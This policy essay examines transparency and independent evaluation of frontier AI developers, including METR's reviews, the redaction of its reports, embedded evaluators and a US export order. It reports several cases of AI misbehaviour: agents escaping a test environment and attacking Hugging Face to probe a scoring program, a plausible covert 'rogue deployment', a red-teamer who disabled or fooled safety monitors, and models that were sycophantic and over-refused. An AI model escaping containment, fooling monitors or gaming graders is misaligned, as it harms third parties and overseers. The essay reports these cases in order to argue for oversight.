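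The newcomers don't explain the whole drop. Without xAI and Midjourney, the 2025 average would be about 45. Even if DeepSeek and Alibaba had scored zero, the other nine companies would have averaged about 55, still below the 2024 figure. But the stricter scoring could explain much of the rest. The index is therefore good evidence that companies disclose little, but weaker evidence that they became more secretive in 2025.

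The index also covers much besides safety, so a company could publish excellent safety papers and still get a low score. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) singles out training data and environmental impact as subjects companies reveal too little about. Earlier results were more encouraging. All eight developers that the researchers scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved, by 19 points on average, although OpenAI gained only one point. Public comparison may have pushed some of them to disclose more, but a single project would have no other developers to be compared with.

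Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 relevant safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none covered systems that are safe by design or the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, and the researchers did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study these topics. Both are natural topics for a publicly funded project. The count leaves out unpublished work, so the companies may have done more research on them than the papers show.

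Competitors sometimes test each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests that each had run on the other's public models, with some safety filters relaxed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that several OpenAI models were too willing to help with misuse, including by giving instructions for biological weapons. Anthropic's models were more cautious about misuse, but they were often sycophantic and refused up to 70% of questions when they were uncertain. Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests. The testing arrangement was informal. An international project could make such tests permanent if it included several developers, or end them if it merged the developers into one.

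### How METR questioned four companies

Outside reviewers can sometimes see what a company does not publish. From February to March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in May it published its findings in its first Frontier Risk Report. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

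These conclusions required information that was not in published papers. For example, METR asked four companies whether their models were designed to allow long reasoning without words, which monitors could not read, and all four said no. METR then tested how well the models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning. It also used companies' private reports of incidents.

Cotra describes the process, which had several stages, in Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify each question in advance, so it planned its argument about risk first and then asked for the information it lacked. It could ask about a specific design but not for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

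METR's contacts at each company then passed the answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff checked them before METR received an official reply. The companies could redact anything they had supplied. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. METR could consult more people only once the redactions were complete, long after it had sent out its questions.

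Cotra wants much more transparency, so she has a reason to stress these drawbacks, and METR has a reason to praise its own report. Even so, their accounts are consistent. METR had unprecedented access under restrictive conditions, and an international project could easily keep both the access and the restrictions.

An investigator who works inside a company has more freedom to explore. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A questionnaire about whether the monitors worked would probably not have revealed this. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read his notes and plans, as they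 can with current models.

Confidentiality was even tighter in this exercise. According to Cotra, only one METR employee knew how it was going, and for three weeks he had to hide this in meetings with his manager. A second person might have suggested other attacks or noticed a mistake. METR has since repeated the exercise at OpenAI with two investigators, one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and they also found several new weaknesses.

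### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's 2025 and 2026 reports differ greatly in how much evidence the public received. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a forerunner of the 2026 questionnaire. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the checklist as a way to make sure that test results were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the published version left out and wrote that none of it had affected the conclusions. The redactions were much heavier in METR's November 2026 report on how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research.

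| Subject of the work | What METR could use | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to the checklist | Details of the checklist, some long extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report |
| Four companies' internal agents, May 2026 | Internal models and answers to a questionnaire | Whatever each company chose to redact |
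| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal test scores, computing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the Anthropic study. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range that METR considered plausible as 1.3 to 3 times, along with a rough estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. At the earlier pace, one year's progress would have taken about 16 months at the low end of the range and three years at the high end. The difference matters for planning how long safety research can take, but outsiders cannot narrow the range without the missing evidence.

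METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything it wished. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that METR could in return disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on redacted material. METR conceded that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. This protection is real but limited, because readers know that some of the argument is hidden but cannot assess the hidden part.

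Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked giving other developers "a roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the dangers that worried METR. An international project that feared covert rivals would probably also use the argument about helping rivals, which is reasonable for details of which methods caused the speedup.

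The argument that publishing reveals too much is less convincing for figures that show only how fast a company is moving. Later in November, OpenAI published richer data about its own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI also released figures on how its models' ability to predict text had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI evidently thought it could publish such figures without giving away too much.

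The two companies' results may differ because AI helps Anthropic more or because the measurements are not comparable. Outsiders can at least ask which explanation is right, because one company published what the other withheld. That could not happen under an exclusive project.

### What access to unredacted reports reveals

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and commented on what the public version omitted. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

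METR was more critical of a section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. After receiving a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, METR decided that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely.

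Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR compared it with a private version and other internal data and wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not have discovered this from the public report alone. Removing sensitive evidence can change the impression a document gives even if every remaining sentence is true, so the understatement doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone.

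This is a strong reason for an international project to show at least one independent group the full version of every safety case. The group should also be free to say publicly that the released version is misleading, and in which direction. METR was able to do this here, although Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates. Legislators could also be shown the full text. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena METR's complete November report from Anthropic.

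### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the attack lasted several days. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents were involved. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

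Investigators had to read the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI held, to work out what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face alone could have described the damage but not explained its cause. The cause matters for safety research because the remedy depends on it. If agents are stealing answers, developers could store the answers elsewhere, but agents that are investigating how people score them could do the same in many other tests.

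The public also learned of the attack because it had an outside victim. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Nobody outside a developer would report an incident that stayed within the developer's systems. An exclusive project would run more of the world's frontier models on its own systems. It would therefore need a duty to report such incidents, and people with enough access to notice if it didn't report one.

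On 28 July METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such cases, including the questions to answer, the access they might need and how to share the results. In September its president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about the attack. But few people can do this work. METR's head, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers, even though it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A single project would need fewer evaluators than several competing companies, which would help while evaluators are scarce. It should still admit more than one group of them, so that the groups can check each other.

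### Evaluators who work inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. McCandlish said this was separate from the November study, but he thought the study showed why embedded evaluators were a good idea, because reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

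Embedded evaluators could overcome the main weakness of a questionnaire, because they can follow up an unexpected remark the same day without first justifying the question to lawyers. However, working inside a company does not by itself give them the right to publish their findings. If the company kept the power to redact that it had in November, evaluators might learn far more without being able to tell the public much of it.

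Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Mother Jones points out that METR is still far from bank examiners' standard of independence. Examiners enter banks under legal authority, whereas METR needs a company's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations. METR did 12 of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, done without company involvement, were on Chinese models whose weights anyone could download. An outside group that wants to look inside a developer's models therefore has to stay on good terms with the developer, unless it releases the weights.

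METR takes no payment for this work, although companies have given it free access to models. One co-author of the November report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the study. METR says its new policy would require such a person to withdraw. It also acknowledges that some staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An international project would face the same problem because the field is small, and the problem might get worse if the project employed most of the specialists whom evaluators know or might want to work for.

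Outside evaluators can also be targets for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A project that shared secret material with evaluators would have to help protect them, perhaps by letting them read the material only on the project's own computers.

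Without inventing anything new, a treaty could improve on this arrangement by giving evaluators a right of entry that the project's managers could not withdraw and letting an independent body decide disputes over redactions. The companies' pledges show that managers can tolerate evaluators in their offices, but not how managers will behave when evaluators want to publish something that could delay a profitable release.

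### The June 2026 ban on foreign users

Governments can also cut off access that a developer wants to provide. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes the company's statement that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic's other models remained available.

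According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find similar ones. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

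The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained them. Nineteen days is too short for the effect on safety research to show up in counts of papers, but the terms of the order show whose work was at risk. The UK's AI Security Institute had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and an order covering all foreign nationals would have stopped its British staff from doing that work. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports that biology researchers were among the few people with access to Mythos 5.

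The order also affected far more people than it named, because Anthropic did not try to separate its customers by nationality and Americans lost access too. Dean Ball, a former White House official, thought users might have to prove their citizenship, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. A university group with students from several countries would have had to exclude some of them or stop using the models.

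An international project would not automatically solve this problem. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would run the project day to day, and the project's staff and users would presumably still be subject to American export law unless the treaty exempted them. Scientists in a member country could then lose access to models that their own government had helped pay for. An exemption for researchers in member countries would prevent this and be worth more to them than a general promise of openness. Members might allow the exemption to be suspended briefly in an emergency, provided that the government suspending it had to explain why to the others.

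The order also suggests that companies are not always the main obstacle to openness. Anthropic wanted to provide these models to foreign customers. However, it had limited Fable 5's ability to help with frontier AI research, which kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing it. At present, outside researchers need both the developer and the host government to allow their work.

### Cooperation between governments without a joint project

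Governments already share some safety research without building AI together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. In 2025, a larger group of institutes tested AI agents in several languages, looking at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The institutes were trying to improve the tests more than to rank the models, because small differences in how two teams set up a test can change the score.

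Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of work the safest for rivals to share. However, China was not a member of the institutes' network, so the exercises provide little evidence about whether the United States and China could do the same. Because the institutes tested a model with public weights, they also avoided the hardest question, whether one country's institute may examine another country's most secret model.

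Scientists from both countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which more than 100 participants from 11 countries helped to shape at a conference in April 2025. The Singapore Consensus divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also argues that competing companies and countries share an interest in some of this work. It is a list of agreed topics, with no shared budget, staff or computing power. The agreement suggests that experts from rival countries could settle on a joint research programme fairly easily, and that the difficult negotiations would be over models and security.

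More than 100 experts write the International AI Safety Report, with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and by October its leaders had decided that a yearly report was too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced shorter updates between editions. This suggests that a large international group can speed up its publications when it only reviews evidence and no member has secrets at stake.

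The International AI Safety Report (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, can assess only what others disclose. Its November 2025 update reported that the number of companies with formal risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain. To find out whether a framework works, reviewers would need the kind of internal evidence that METR saw. The update also put the best models with public weights less than a year behind the leading models. Academics can therefore study fairly recent models in depth without anyone's permission. They would have less opportunity to do so under an exclusive project if its members stopped releasing new models this way.

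### What AI researchers have said they want

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. A strong majority thought research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it, and about two-thirds wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 70% of those asked wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Most people invited to each survey did not respond, and opinions may have changed a great deal since.

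Neither survey asked whether governments should develop AI in a single international project, but the 2019 results give some indication of how researchers might react to one. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to manage AI in the public interest, and low trust in national militaries. They also endorsed review by the institutions that do the research, not a government veto. Researchers who would accept review of their papers by an international scientific board might therefore object to review by security officials, as George Davida did when the NSA asked to see cryptography papers in advance.
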